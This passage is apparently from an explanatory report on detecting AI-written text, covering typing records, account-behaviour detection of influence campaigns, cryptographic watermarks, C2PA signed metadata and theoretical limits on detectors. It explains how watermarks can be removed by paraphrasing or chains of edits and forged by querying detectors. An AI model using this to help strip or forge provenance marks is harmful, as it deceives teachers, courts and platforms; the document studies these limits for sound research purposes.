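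Condrey, who works for the company Writerslogic, then trained a simple classifier on seven features of typing and tested it on essays by 4,971 writers. It had an AUC of 0.83 across copied text and several kinds of simulated typing. If the scores follow normal curves of equal width, the classifier would catch only about 16% of such text at a 1% false positive rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, if all 100 AI-written ones had been typed in by hand, it would flag about 16 of them, along with nine essays by honest students. Condrey reports that plain copying is considerably easier to detect than the combined figure suggests, but gives no separate rate for it.

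Zhu and colleagues instead tested whether a person was typing at all. Their detector caught 17 of 20 sessions in which an AI agent operated the browser and flagged none of the 17 sessions by people. But with so few human sessions, a detector that wrongly flags 16% of people would still flag none of them about one time in 20. A person who copies out an AI-written essay would also correctly pass as a human typist.

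Typing records look most useful in exams because, unlike with homework, the examiner controls the software and can stop candidates from bringing in other text. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) recommends using them alongside text detectors in exams, and cites recent studies in which typing records distinguished authentic writing from copied and AI-generated answers.

### What the records cost the writer

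Students have to let someone watch them write an essay to prove that they wrote it. In Zhu and colleagues' survey, people who read Humanly's certificates rated them 4.36 out of 5 for qualities such as fairness and trustworthiness. People who wrote under observation rated their own experience 3.73 on average, and some were uneasy about the detailed recording. Each group had only 30 people, all of whom were paid and had no grade at stake. Students facing a misconduct hearing might feel more strongly.

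Typing rhythm is also personal enough to identify people. Condrey proposes rounding every interval to the nearest five milliseconds or so, which should blur individual habits but preserve pauses of a second or more. The paper estimates the privacy gain from earlier studies rather than measuring it.

Honest writers can still come under suspicion. Humanly counts frequent exits from the page and rapid growth of the text as anomalies, although it doesn't record what the writer did while away. A student who keeps checking a dictionary, or who drafts on paper and then types the essay up, would look much like someone copying from a chatbot. Condrey lists people whose typing could cause errors: second-language writers, slow typists, older people, and anyone with a motor impairment or under stress. Users of dictation software produce no keystrokes. One large study that Condrey cites found negligible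 differences between demographic groups, but it concerned formal writing tests.

A voluntary record is easier to justify than a compulsory one. It gives an honest student a better defence than disputing a classifier's score, and the student can choose what to share. But once most of a class hands in records, a teacher may start to suspect the few students who don't.

### Accounts instead of texts

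Social media platforms and AI companies also use behaviour to find coordinated influence campaigns, in which one group secretly runs many accounts. Investigators look at which accounts post at the same times, share the same links or reply to each other, and an AI company can also see the requests that produced the posts. Using a language model to word every post differently doesn't change these patterns or records.

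In April 2025, Anthropic reported that it had banned the operators of a commercial service that used Claude to run more than 100 political personas on social media. Claude wrote the personas' comments and decided when an account should like, share or ignore a real user's post. In June 2025, OpenAI described a network, probably based in China, that used ChatGPT to write posts and replies to its own posts. The operators had also asked ChatGPT to help write a performance review of their work, and the accounts' behaviour closely matched that review. The review would still have been in OpenAI's logs even if the operators had thoroughly reworded the posts.

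The companies chose which success stories to publish. These accounts don't include how many campaigns went unnoticed or how many innocent users came under suspicion, so there is no detection rate to compare with those for watermarks. Volunteers for a genuine cause also post similar messages on the same day, so the method could wrongly flag them. It also requires companies to analyse private conversations, and it fails if the operators run an open-weight model themselves. It can't help a teacher assess a single essay, because there is no network of related activity to examine.

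### What outlasts the wording

Semantic watermarks give the clearest support for expecting detection to last longer when it targets something a rewording has to keep. In Huo and colleagues' test on book summaries, thorough paraphrasing lowered detection by 10 percentage points for SAMark and by 66 for the green list. But a rewording doesn't have to keep the meaning exactly. A student can drop a sentence, add an example or shift the emphasis and still have an acceptable essay, whereas polymorphic viruses were exposed because they had to decrypt exactly the same body every time.

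Stored outputs only partly support the expectation. In Krishna and colleagues' tests, detection by searching stored outputs held up better than the token watermark, but the better search method relied on rare words, which a paraphrase tends to keep. Surface and meaning are therefore less separate than the malware comparison suggests, because a paraphrase has to keep some of the wording to stay about the same thing.

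Drafting records and account activity don't really test the expectation, because they don't depend on any feature of the text. Rewording leaves them intact, but they are missing whenever the writing wasn't monitored.

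## What can cryptography guarantee about origin?

The evidence so far consists mostly of measurements, in which a detector caught a certain share of certain texts after a certain amount of rewording. Cryptographers try instead to prove that a scheme holds against every attacker with realistic computing power, usually by assuming that some well-studied mathematical problem is hard. They can prove four different things about a mark of origin:

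- *Undetectability*: nobody can notice the mark without the key.
- *Unforgeability*: nobody can produce the mark without the key.
- *Public verification*: anyone can check for the mark.
- *Robustness*: the mark survives editing.

A scheme can have some of these properties without the others. Anyone can check the signature on a program, and nobody can forge it without the private key, but the signature is visible, and changing one byte of the program invalidates it. A green-list watermark survives some editing, but only the key holder can test for it, and someone who studies enough output may notice that the model favours certain words. Publishing the key would let anyone test for the watermark, but it would also let anyone add the watermark to their own text.

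### Watermarks that nobody can notice

Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) precisely defined the first guarantee in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. A watermark is undetectable if no efficient program without the key can tell the watermarked model from the original, even if it can send any number of requests and choose each one based on earlier answers. The provider can still detect the watermark with the key. Such a watermark can't noticeably harm the writing, because the harm would make it detectable without the key.

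Aaronson's scheme falls short of this. It preserves the odds within a single text, but it reuses the same random numbers whenever the same few words recur, so someone who collects enough answers could spot the repetition. Christ and colleagues avoid this by giving every answer its own random numbers. Their scheme treats text as a string of ones and zeros, about 17 per token for GPT-4:

1. The model starts its answer with ordinary randomness, while the software keeps track of how improbable the opening is.
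2. Once the opening is so improbable that no other answer is likely to share it, the software combines it with the key to calculate a number u between 0 and 1 for each later digit.
3. The software writes a 1 if u is no higher than the probability the model gives to 1, and otherwise writes a 0.

The opening works like a serial number that looks like normal prose. Its endpoint isn't given to the checker, so the checker tries every possible one. For each, it recalculates the number u assigned to each binary digit, then adds ln(1/u) to the score if the digit is 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) if it is 0. Unrelated text averages 1 per digit. Watermarked text averages 1.69 where the model gave 1 and 0 equal probability, but only 1.06 where it gave one of them a 99% probability.

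The proof of a negligible false positive rate uses a very strict threshold. A text must score λ standard deviations above chance, where λ is the security parameter, a number that sets how hard the scheme is to break. Suppose λ is 100, and an 800-token essay has two bits of entropy per token, equivalent to two coin tosses. The essay would score about nine standard deviations above chance, which is overwhelming evidence by ordinary standards but far below 100. A lower threshold would probably work well, but the provider would have to calculate its false positive rate separately.

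Christ and colleagues also prove that no undetectable watermark can work on text with very low entropy. If a request has only a few plausible answers, a user can repeat it many times and notice any change in how often each answer appears. A three-line function with only one sensible form therefore can't carry an undetectable mark, however well the watermark is engineered.

The scheme is weak against rewording because it guarantees detection only if a stretch of text with enough entropy stays intact. Its inventors acknowledge that paraphrasing or substituting synonyms might remove the mark. They also prove that no undetectable watermark can be completely unremovable if users have a certain kind of control over the model's answers. At 2023 prices, the removal method in their proof would have raised the cost of an 8,000-token text from $0.48 to about $960, so the result matters more as a limit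 on what anyone can prove than as a practical threat.

### Hiding the redundancy

Engineers use error-correcting codes to send data over noisy lines. These codes add redundancy so that the receiver can repair damage. The simplest code repeats every digit three times, so 010 becomes 000111000. If noise turns this into 010110001, a third of the digits are wrong, but a majority vote within each group of three still gives 010. The vote would give the wrong digit if two errors fell in the same group.

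A watermark could use this kind of redundancy to survive editing, but the repetition would be obvious. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) describes a way to hide it. The key is a secret list of small groups of positions in a string of 0s and 1s. The software chooses strings in which nearly every group contains an even number of 1s, while in a random string only about half the groups do. A person without the list can't tell the two kinds of string apart.

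In a simplified example, the list has 1,000 groups of three positions, and the original string passes every check. If someone then flips a share p of the digits at random, each group still passes with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2p)³:

| Digits flipped at random | Checks passed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000 |
| 10% | 756 |
| 25% | 563 |
| 50% | 500 (same as chance) |

Chance variation is about 16 checks, so the pattern is still visible when a quarter of the digits are wrong. In practice, each group needs more than three positions, because an outsider could find groups that small by trying every combination. But an error in any extra position can also spoil the check, so Christ and Gunn let the group size grow only with the logarithm of the string's length.

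To watermark an answer, the software uses a fresh string of this kind in place of random numbers. Suppose the model gives the next digit a 30% chance of being 1. If the hidden string has a 1 in that position, the software writes 1 60% of the time, and if the string has a 0, it writes 0. The hidden string has as many 1s as 0s on average, so the overall chance is still 30%. Even before anyone edits the text, it is therefore an imperfect copy of the hidden string, and it is least accurate where the model was most certain. Editing adds more errors, and the code has to tolerate both kinds.

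*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) explains that any watermark that is both undetectable and robust must contain a pseudorandom code, which produces strings that look random but that the detector still recognises after errors. For example, a watermarked model asked for a random sequence of "apple" and "orange" would have to produce such a string.

The guarantees depend on assumptions that can turn out to be false. Christ and Gunn assume that finding hidden patterns in noisy data is hard, a problem cryptographers have studied closely. They also offer a version that rests on a less standard assumption, which an anonymous reviewer pointed out was false for the parameters they had chosen. They changed the parameters and kept the result. They also corrected a separate mistake in their proof of robustness.

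### What editing the proofs cover

Christ and Gunn prove that their watermark survives random substitutions at any fixed rate below 50%. With an added assumption, roughly that the text doesn't repeat words too often, it also survives random deletions at any rate below 100%. The watermark also survives when someone cuts the text down, as long as enough entropy remains.

The new proofs apply to "sufficiently long" texts, and the length needed grows as the error rate approaches its limit. They don't show that an 800-token essay is long enough, so the apparent large advantage over commercial watermarks may not hold for texts that short.

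Later work covers more kinds of editing. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) tolerates any mixture of substitutions, insertions and deletions up to a fixed share of the text's length. In *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, Wang and Shang (2025) present an efficient scheme that resists edits in tests on small models, and a separate theoretical scheme with a proof of undetectability. The use of two schemes suggests that it is still hard to combine practical performance with the strongest proof.

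A free paraphrase can fall outside all these limits. When the student changes "Rigid alliances turned a regional crisis into a world war" to "Because the alliances were so inflexible, a local dispute grew into a global conflict", only four of the ten original words remain. The change takes at least ten word substitutions and insertions, or 100% of the original length, so a proof that covers edits to 20% or even 50% of the words doesn't apply.

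The changes that paraphrasing makes also aren't random. Some of the watermark may survive, but a provider has to test it on real paraphrases to find out how much, as with any other watermark.

### A mark inside an open-weight model

People who run an open-weight model themselves can leave out all these schemes. In *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, Christ, Gunn and colleagues put the mark into the model's parameters instead. A language model's last layer has a bias for each token, a number that makes the token more or less likely in every context. Before releasing the model, the provider adds a small random amount to each bias and keeps these amounts as the key.

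Anyone with the key can check a copy of the model by comparing its biases with the list. The provider can also check a text by adding up the amounts for each distinct token in it. Tokens with positive amounts appear more often in watermarked text, so the total tends to be high. This is like a fixed green list whose tokens have different weights. The weighted total worked much better than counting the favoured tokens.

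The researchers prove that an attacker who doesn't know too much can't remove the mark without damaging the model. The proof has to exclude anyone who could train an equally good model from scratch, because they could ignore the watermarked one. It assumes that the attacker's best guess at the original biases is the watermarked biases, with uncertainty that follows a bell curve in every direction. Such an attacker doesn't know which way to change the biases, so they have to make much larger changes than the provider did. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the changes would have to be roughly 60 times as large, ignoring constants in the formula.

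For checks on text, the proof covers only attackers who alter the biases in the last layer. Christ and colleagues argue informally that changing other parts of the model wouldn't help, but leave a proof to future work.

They tested the scheme on two small models, OPT-1.3B and OPT-6.7B, using stories, essays and code of about 300 tokens. With a strong enough mark, they detected at least 80% of the unaltered texts from the smaller model. They then tried to remove the mark by adding random noise to the biases, and had another language model rate the writing out of 100. Text from the unmarked model scored 59.9. Under the strongest attack they tested, detection fell to 50% only when the score had dropped to 0. Detection fell partly because the damaged models' texts were so repetitive that they contained too few different tokens to test.

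The result is striking, but it covers only crude attacks such as adding random noise. A determined person would more likely retrain the model on other text. The researchers cite an earlier experiment in which further training destroyed a different watermark that a model had learned. Their own watermark survived a moderate number of random token swaps, but they did not test paraphrasing. The guarantee is also weak for short texts. At one of the milder settings, it is meaningful only for texts with at least 125 different tokens, and most of the test texts had fewer than 100.

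### Checking without showing the text

A school or company that wants to test a text usually has to send it to the provider and trust the answer. This is awkward for a law firm with a confidential report, or for anyone in a dispute with the provider.

One solution is to hide a digital signature in the text. The provider needs a private key to add the signature, but anyone can check it with the public key. It is hard to fit a whole signature into word choices. Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VOW*, tested a scheme of this type that needs about 1,000 tokens. It detected 97.4% of unedited texts of that length but failed after synonym replacement. Its output also had a perplexity of 1,885, compared with 5.1 for unwatermarked text.

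Their own system, VOW, keeps the key with the provider but hides the text from it. It uses a green list in which the key, a token and the two tokens before it determine whether that token is green. The provider first publishes a signed record that fixes the key and the test, without revealing the key. A check then works as follows:

1. The checker turns each group of three tokens into a number h, raises it to a secret random power r, and sends the result, hʳ, to the provider. Because r is random, hʳ reveals nothing about the words.
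2. The provider raises hʳ to the power of its key k and returns the result, with a proof that it used the key in the published record.
3. The checker verifies the proof and reverses its own step, which leaves hᵏ. This determines whether the token is green.
4. The checker counts the green tokens and calculates how likely that count would be by chance.

The arithmetic uses a number system in which nobody knows an efficient way to work out k from the results. The provider can refuse to answer, but it can't give a false answer that passes the check. The checker can also keep a record of the exchange, which a court or appeals panel could later verify against the text without the provider's help.

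VOW detected 99.4% of unedited 200-token texts, with a threshold meant to flag one human text in 100,000. In a test on a million unwatermarked texts, it flagged six. The watermark reduced the model's share of correct solutions on a set of programming problems from 55% to 50%.

This privacy doesn't make the mark more durable. After a language model paraphrased the texts, VOW detected fewer than 10% of them, even at a 1% false positive rate, and none of the other schemes tested remained reliable. Luan and colleagues recommend VOW only for text that is still largely intact. A negative result on a thoroughly reworded essay would be nearly useless as evidence of who wrote it, even though the calculation could be verified as correct.

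### Why forged marks matter

AI-written text can pass as human if it loses its watermark. Forging a watermark can make human text, or another company's output, look as if it came from a particular model. If forgery is easy, even correct detections become weak evidence, because anyone whose text is flagged can claim that someone else planted the watermark.

A low false positive rate doesn't protect against deliberate forgery, because it only measures how often a detector flags human-written text by chance. With a rate of one in 100,000, the expected number of false positives among 10,000 human-written texts is 0.1, so ten forgeries would outnumber them a hundred to one. Luan and colleagues show that someone without the key can use a detector's detailed answers to assemble text that passes as watermarked. The attack worked against all three green-list detectors they tried. VOW's privacy makes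 such misuse harder to stop, since the provider can't see what people submit. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their detectors, which reduces this risk but means the public can't verify text independently.

A watermark that survives editing can also help a forger, who may need to change only a few words to make a harmless watermarked text offensive. Christ and Gunn therefore propose two detectors for the same text. The private one tolerates editing, so a teacher could use it to check whether a model was involved. The public one is designed to report only passages that the model produced word for word. A newspaper would need that exactness before attributing a quotation to a chatbot.

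*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) tries to make a watermark that survives small edits and resists forgery. Its checker accepts a text that contains a passage close enough to part of an original answer, and a forger without the private key can't get anything else accepted. This limits forgery to small changes, but a small change can reverse the meaning, as when "not" is deleted from "The alliances did not cause the war." A scheme that measures closeness by wording has to accept both versions or reject honest edits of the same size.

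### What a C2PA record proves

Signed metadata makes no attempt to hide. A C2PA record, known as a manifest, is a set of statements about a file with a signature over all of them. When an AI company produces a file, its software does roughly the following:

1. It calculates a hash of the content, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does.
2. It writes a set of statements, called assertions. One contains the fingerprint, and others might record that an AI system generated the file or that someone edited it.
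3. It hashes each assertion and lists these hashes in a single document, the claim. imgkey's *C2PA manifest structure* gives the example of a claim from Adobe Photoshop, which also names the software version.
4. The company signs the claim with its private key.
5. The software attaches everything to the file or, as C2PA's guidance suggests for formats with no room for it, stores it in a separate repository.

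The chain of hashes lets one signature protect the whole record. Changing an assertion changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one in the signed claim.

Under C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, software first validates the signature, then any time-stamp, and then checks whether the issuer has revoked the credential. Next it checks the assertions, then the records of any earlier files that went into this one, and finally the content itself. If everything matches, the person checking knows who signed the record, what the signer stated, and that nobody has altered the file since. The statements may still be false, because a signer can lie or lose control of a key, as happened to the Taiwanese companies whose keys were used for Stuxnet.

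Suppose a student has Claude produce an essay as a PDF with a C2PA record. If the student handed in that file, the record would be excellent evidence of the essay's origin, far better than a watermark score. But copying the essay into a word processor transfers the text without the record, so the new document has no link to the PDF.

C2PA can now embed the record in the text itself, using 256 invisible characters from Unicode, the standard that assigns a code to every letter and symbol. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) explains that each character represents a byte of the record, so the record can survive copying and pasting. Constable and Hadley, who work on Unicode, object that this breaks the standard's rules for those characters. A 5,000-byte record would also more than double the number of characters in a 600-word essay. According to Docs.rs' *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*,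 which documents software for embedding records this way, the specification recommends the method only where no other is feasible. For source code, C2PA can place the record in a comment, which is as easy to delete as any other.

An embedded record that survives copying still stops matching the text once the student changes a word. A checker could then learn that an AI company signed some earlier version, but only if the student left the record in place.

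### Signing human work instead

Signed metadata, like code signing, helps a source such as a news agency show where a file came from, but it can't expose someone who removes the metadata to hide their use of AI.

An alternative is to sign human-made work and treat unsigned work with more caution. This is close to C2PA's original purpose. An early version of C2PA's specification complains that creators had no secure way to attach information such as authorship to their work. How much an unsigned text would reveal depends on how many honest people sign. In the earlier example of 1,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, suppose that only honest students sign:

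| Honest students who sign | Unsigned essays | Share of unsigned essays that are AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 991 | 10% |
| 50% | 550 | 18% |
| 90% | 190 | 53% |

If few people sign their work, a missing signature is almost no evidence that AI wrote the text. Even if 90% of honest students sign, nearly half of the unsigned essays are still honest work, perhaps by students who had technical trouble or didn't want software to monitor them.

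The example also overstates what signatures can achieve, because students who used AI could sign too. A camera can sign a photograph as it takes it, which ties the signature to light reaching a sensor (though someone could still photograph a screen). A keyboard can't tie a signature to the origin of the text in this way, because a person can type out what an AI wrote. Drafting records can't rule out copying for the same reason. A student's signature on an essay therefore shows only that the student vouches for it.

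Unlike a signature, a time-stamp from a trusted service can confirm that a particular file existed at a particular time, which C2PA calls "proof of existence". A writer who time-stamps successive drafts can later show how the work developed, without a provider or school having to record every keystroke. The writer could still fabricate drafts while working, but not after an accusation. For an archive, a time-stamp from before 2020 would be strong evidence that today's chatbots had no part in a text, however closely its style resembles theirs.

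## Does theory set a limit on every detector?

Theory limits any detector that relies only on the text. If a person and a model could both have written an essay, no analysis of its wording can prove which of them did. How much this matters in practice depends on how often their writing overlaps, and in 2023 researchers began to argue about what that overlap means for detection.

### Measuring the overlap

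*Who Wrote This?* treats human and AI writing as random draws from the same set of possible essays, where a given essay can be more likely to come from one source than the other. Total variation distance (TV) measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no essay can come from both sources.

Suppose an assignment has only three possible answers:

| Essay | Chance that a person writes it | Chance that a model writes it |
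|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 30% |
| B | 30% | 30% |
| C | 20% | 40% |

The chances differ by 20, 0 and 20 percentage points. Half the total is 20 points, so TV is 0.2. This is also the largest possible gap between a detector's true positive rate and its false positive rate. A detector that flags only essay C catches 40% of the AI essays and wrongly flags 20% of the human ones. Flagging B as well raises both rates by 30 points, so the gap stays at 20 points.

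If half of all essays are AI-written, no detector can have an error rate below (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the distributions of human and AI essays. A TV of 0.2, for example, gives a minimum error rate of 40%. Better software can bring a detector closer to this limit but not past it. Error-free detection would require a TV of 1, which means people never write anything a model might write.

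### The bound

Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, turned this into a limit on AUROC (the AUC of earlier sections), the chance that a detector ranks a random AI text above a random human one. For every detector,

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUROC | Most AI text that a detector can catch at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
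| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.89 | 0.994 | 90% |

The last column is TV plus the 1% false positive rate, because the true positive rate can't exceed the false positive rate by more than TV. This also limits AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate. If TV is 0.5, the curve can start no higher than 0.5 and can't reach 1 until the false positive rate is at least 0.5. The area is then at most 0.375 under the first half of the curve (an average height of 0.75 times a width of 0.5) and at most 0.5 under the second half, for a total of 0.875.

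The last column is more useful to a school. With a TV of 0.5, even the best detector would miss about half of the AI essays.

### What more text adds

*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) accepts the bound but argues that it makes detection look harder than it is. If the TV is 0.1 for one sentence, it can be much higher for a hundred sentences from the same source. The paper shows that unless the two distributions are identical, the TV between collections of independent samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as the collections grow.

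In an invented example, 55% of a model's sentences have some feature, such as a certain rhythm, and 45% of people's sentences have it. TV for one sentence is 0.1. The best detector counts the sentences with the feature, and a normal approximation gives these results for longer texts:

| Independent sentences | AUROC | AI texts caught at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 1% |
| 30 | 0.78 | 11% |
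| 100 | 0.92 | 38% |
| 400 | 0.998 | 95% |

A 30-sentence essay is far too short for detection here, but a social media account with 400 posts could be detected. In Chakraborty and colleagues' formula, the number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI text, so halving that distance quadruples the text required.

That number is always enough, up to a constant, but sometimes a much smaller one is too. If 10% of a model's sentences contain a phrase that people never use, TV for one sentence is again 0.1, but the phrase would appear at least once in 96% of the model's 30-sentence essays and in no human ones. A rare but distinctive feature is therefore much better evidence than a slight general tendency.

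Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments support the general trend, though some of the improvements look too large. When a simple classifier received two passages from the same source instead of one, its AUROC rose from 0.73 to 0.97. If its scores followed normal curves, a second independent passage should have raised the AUROC only to about 0.81. Something else probably helped, perhaps the way the researchers combined passages into pairs. They also found that paraphrasing lowered a detector's performance by about 15%, but longer texts were still easier to detect.

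The weakest assumption is that sentences are independent. Sentences in an essay share a subject and a style, so the thirtieth adds less evidence than the first. If the 400 sentences come in paragraphs of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each paragraph, a standard correction from survey statistics shows that they provide only as much evidence as about 108 independent sentences. The detection rate then falls from 95% to about 41%.

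Chakraborty and colleagues' second theorem allows for related samples, but adds terms that grow with the number of related samples and how strongly they are related. A longer essay also contains more related sentences, so the theorem is least reassuring when those sentences are closely related and human and AI writing differ only slightly.

Collecting more samples also assumes that they all have the same source. A teacher could pool a student's essays from a whole year, but the student may have used a chatbot for only one of them.

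### Have newer models moved closer to human writing?

Sadasivan and colleagues expected detection to get harder as models improved and imitated people more closely. They trained small models on an artificial language, where they could calculate TV exactly, and found that larger models had a lower TV. They found the same trend across four sizes of GPT-2 after sorting its vocabulary into five groups to make the calculation manageable. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and sorting tens of thousands of tokens into five groups discards most of the differences a detector could use.

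Detection results provide a more current test. A detector's true and false positive rates can't differ by more than TV, so TV must be at least as large as the gap a detector achieves, apart from sampling error. In Nakajima and Mizuno's study of scientific abstracts, which included models released as late as August 2026, detectors trained on a given model version typically caught 99.9% of that version's rewrites at a 1% false positive rate. TV was therefore typically at least about 0.99.

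On this evidence, the predicted convergence has not happened for ordinary chatbot output. One likely reason is that companies train chatbots to be helpful assistants with a consistent manner rather than to write like a randomly chosen person.

A detector may fail because it relies on the wrong features, so its failure doesn't show that the total variation distance (TV) is small. Most of GPT-5's rewrites escaped detectors trained on output from OpenAI's earlier models, but a detector trained on GPT-5's output might have caught nearly all of them.

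TV also depends on whose writing the model's output is compared with. *Who Wrote This?* points out that a schoolchild in an exam, a novelist and a scientist writing in a second language don't share one distribution, and that a model's output changes with the request. A general-purpose detector has to work for the most similar pair of human and AI writing it will be used on, which may be much closer than the average pair. This explains how researchers who built detectors only for Graduate Record Examination essays could report near-perfect detection without bias against non-native speakers, while the detectors in the Stanford study wrongly flagged most of the TOEFL essays.

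Someone could also train a model to imitate a particular writer. Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem covers this case, in which TV could be much lower than for an ordinary chatbot.

### Does a watermark escape the bound?

A watermark deliberately makes AI writing differ from human writing. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that this can make TV high enough to put the bound close to 1. In the earlier green-list example, a 200-token text contained 100 green tokens instead of the 50 expected by chance. For a checker who can count the green tokens, TV is above 0.99.

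The bound still applies, but the watermark changes the TV in it, and that change depends on having the key. If a scheme preserves the model's odds, its texts averaged over all keys have the same distribution as unwatermarked texts, so TV for a single text is unchanged for someone without the key.

Rewording brings TV back down. If a quarter of the excess green tokens survive, TV for the green count is about 0.7. At a 1% false positive rate, the maximum detection rate is then about 70%, although the actual detection rate in that example was about 40%.

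Sadasivan and colleagues also apply their theorem to paraphrased text. If a paraphraser's output is distributed almost like human writing, even for someone with the watermark's key, a detector can catch it only by flagging human writing almost as often. The watermark's developers therefore need a mark that survives paraphrasing, because a better threshold alone can't solve the problem.

### The theorem in "Watermarks in the Sand"

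In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) ask whether any watermark could survive every attack. They call a watermark *strong* if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. A *weak* watermark only has to withstand specified changes, such as edits to a limited share of the words.

An adversary doesn't have to keep the original meaning. A student who wants a good grade needs only an essay that would earn the same grade, which may make a different argument. The theorem therefore measures quality by how well a text answers the request, and makes four assumptions:

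- The detector flags text unrelated to its key with a probability of at most ε.
- The adversary can judge the quality of a text.
- The adversary can make small random changes, each of which has at least a probability p of preserving quality.
- Chains of such changes connect all the sufficiently good answers, and after about t successful changes the result no longer depends on the starting text.

Under these assumptions, an adversary can turn a watermarked text into an unmarked one of at least equal quality with a probability of about (1 − ε)/2, after a number of attempts proportional to t/p. The adversary needs neither the key nor any knowledge of how the watermark works. If the false positive rate ε is 1%, the probability is about 50%. It is halved because this version assumes connections only among answers of at least median quality. If the connections extend to nearly all answers, the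 probability rises to almost 99%.

The proof treats changing the text like shuffling a deck of cards, where after enough shuffles the order reveals nothing about the original order. After enough changes, the text reveals nothing about the watermarked original, so it is unrelated to the key. The detector therefore flags it no more often than any other unrelated text, which is at most ε, the limit on the false positive rate. Keeping this rate low protects honest writers, but it also protects an adversary who makes enough changes.

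### Do the assumptions hold?

Zhang and colleagues defend the first ability, judging quality, by arguing that checking an answer is usually no harder than producing one. Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, tested this by comparing automated judges with people on 795 altered texts. The best judge had an F1 score of 77%, which makes it unreliable over a long series of changes, because each wrongly approved change can make the text a little worse.

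However, the judges were models from 2025 or earlier, and better judges would weaken this objection. In *Watermarking in the Sand* (2023), a blog post about the theorem, Edelman, Zhang and Barak predict that progress in AI will favour the attacker, since stronger models can judge and revise text better but don't make watermarks easier to embed. A person can also judge quality without software, though that takes time.

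The assumption that repeated changes erase all trace of the starting text did worse. Harel-Canada and colleagues made up to 1,000 small changes to each text, then had language models identify which of two possible originals it came from. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests, with stronger models handling the few cases that the first model got wrong. If the changes had erased all trace of the original, the models would have been right only half the time.

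This shows that the process in the proof was nowhere near complete. The watermarks may still have been removed, because a model can recognise an essay by its examples long after the marked words have gone. Erasing every trace of the original essay is enough to remove a watermark, but an adversary may need to change much less.

It may also be impossible to turn some good answers into others through small changes without producing bad text along the way. Harel-Canada and colleagues give the example of turning *Star Wars* into *The Lord of the Rings*. Partway through, the story would probably be a muddle of both. But an adversary needs to reach only one good story without a watermark, not every good story, and might accept a temporary loss of quality on the way.

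The theorem doesn't apply to requests with only one good answer, such as a request to solve a set of equations that has one solution. But Zhang and colleagues note that a watermark can't work for those requests either.

Harel-Canada and colleagues then tested three watermarks against seven ways of changing the text. On average, the watermarks disappeared 26% of the time, or about 10% once the researchers excluded texts that human reviewers judged worse than the original. Zhang and colleagues had found only slight losses of quality, but they had used a language model to judge quality.

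The 10% average understates the risk from a determined person, who would look for the most effective method. The most successful combination worked 49% of the time, even after human review. That review relied on ten volunteers, who saw at most 20 texts per combination. An essay can also be slightly worse than the original and still get a good grade. These results are good evidence that removal was harder in practice in 2025 than the theorem might suggest, but they don't refute the theorem, which sets no limit on how long the adversary can keep trying.

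### Guarantees against limited editing

The theorem is compatible with the robustness proofs in the previous section, because those proofs assume a limit on how much the adversary can change. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives another such guarantee. Its watermark remains detectable whenever the edited text "approximates enough blocks" of the model's output, and with longer excerpts it can also identify the individual user.

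In Zhang and colleagues' terms, these are weak watermarks, and a thorough rewrite can fall outside their guarantees.

### Why a beatable detector can still be useful

None of these theorems shows that detection is useless. Antivirus software remained useful after Cohen proved that perfect virus detection is impossible. Zhang and colleagues themselves think weak watermarks can help keep AI-generated text out of training data, where often nobody is trying to hide it, and can make cheating and misinformation less convenient.

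In the LessWrong discussion *watermarking considered overrated*, one commenter considers watermarking a lost cause because imitating people as well as possible conflicts with telling AI text from theirs, which makes the task "impossible in the limit". Another expects much spam to come from unsophisticated people who wouldn't remove a watermark even with a strong incentive.

The first argument is stronger against classifiers than against watermarks, since a watermark can preserve the model's imitation of human writing and still be detectable with a key. The second depends on how much trouble evasion takes. Suppose 100 students hand in AI-written essays:

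| What the students do | Students | Detection rate | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand in the text unchanged | 70 | 90% | 63 |
| Edit it lightly | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Reword it thoroughly | 10 | 0% | 0 |

The detector never catches a determined student, but it catches 73 of the 100. If rewording became effortless and most students did it, that number would fall sharply. Software has already made rewording easy. The remaining work is mostly checking the result, since an automatic rewrite can introduce factual errors. A student who cares about the grade has to find those errors, while a spammer may not bother.

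The same 73% would be much less reassuring to an election authority worried about a foreign influence campaign. The people it most wants to catch have the money and motivation to reword everything, so they are likely to be among those it misses.

Usefulness also depends on what someone does with a positive result. A journal editor may need only a reasonable suspicion to ask an author about a manuscript. Expelling a student requires much stronger evidence, and a court may require more still. *Who Wrote This?* gives the example of a detector that catches 95% of AI essays and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If half of all essays are AI-written, 95% of its flags are correct, but if 1% are, only 16% of its flags are correct. A flag with a 16% chance of being correct might justify a second look but not a punishment.

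A detector's display can hide this difference. A result of "98% AI-generated" may be a model's raw score or the share of sentences that resemble AI text, even though it looks like the probability that a machine wrote the essay. Even a correctly calculated probability depends on the assumed share of essays that are AI-written, and a company that tested its detector on equal numbers of human and AI texts may have assumed half.

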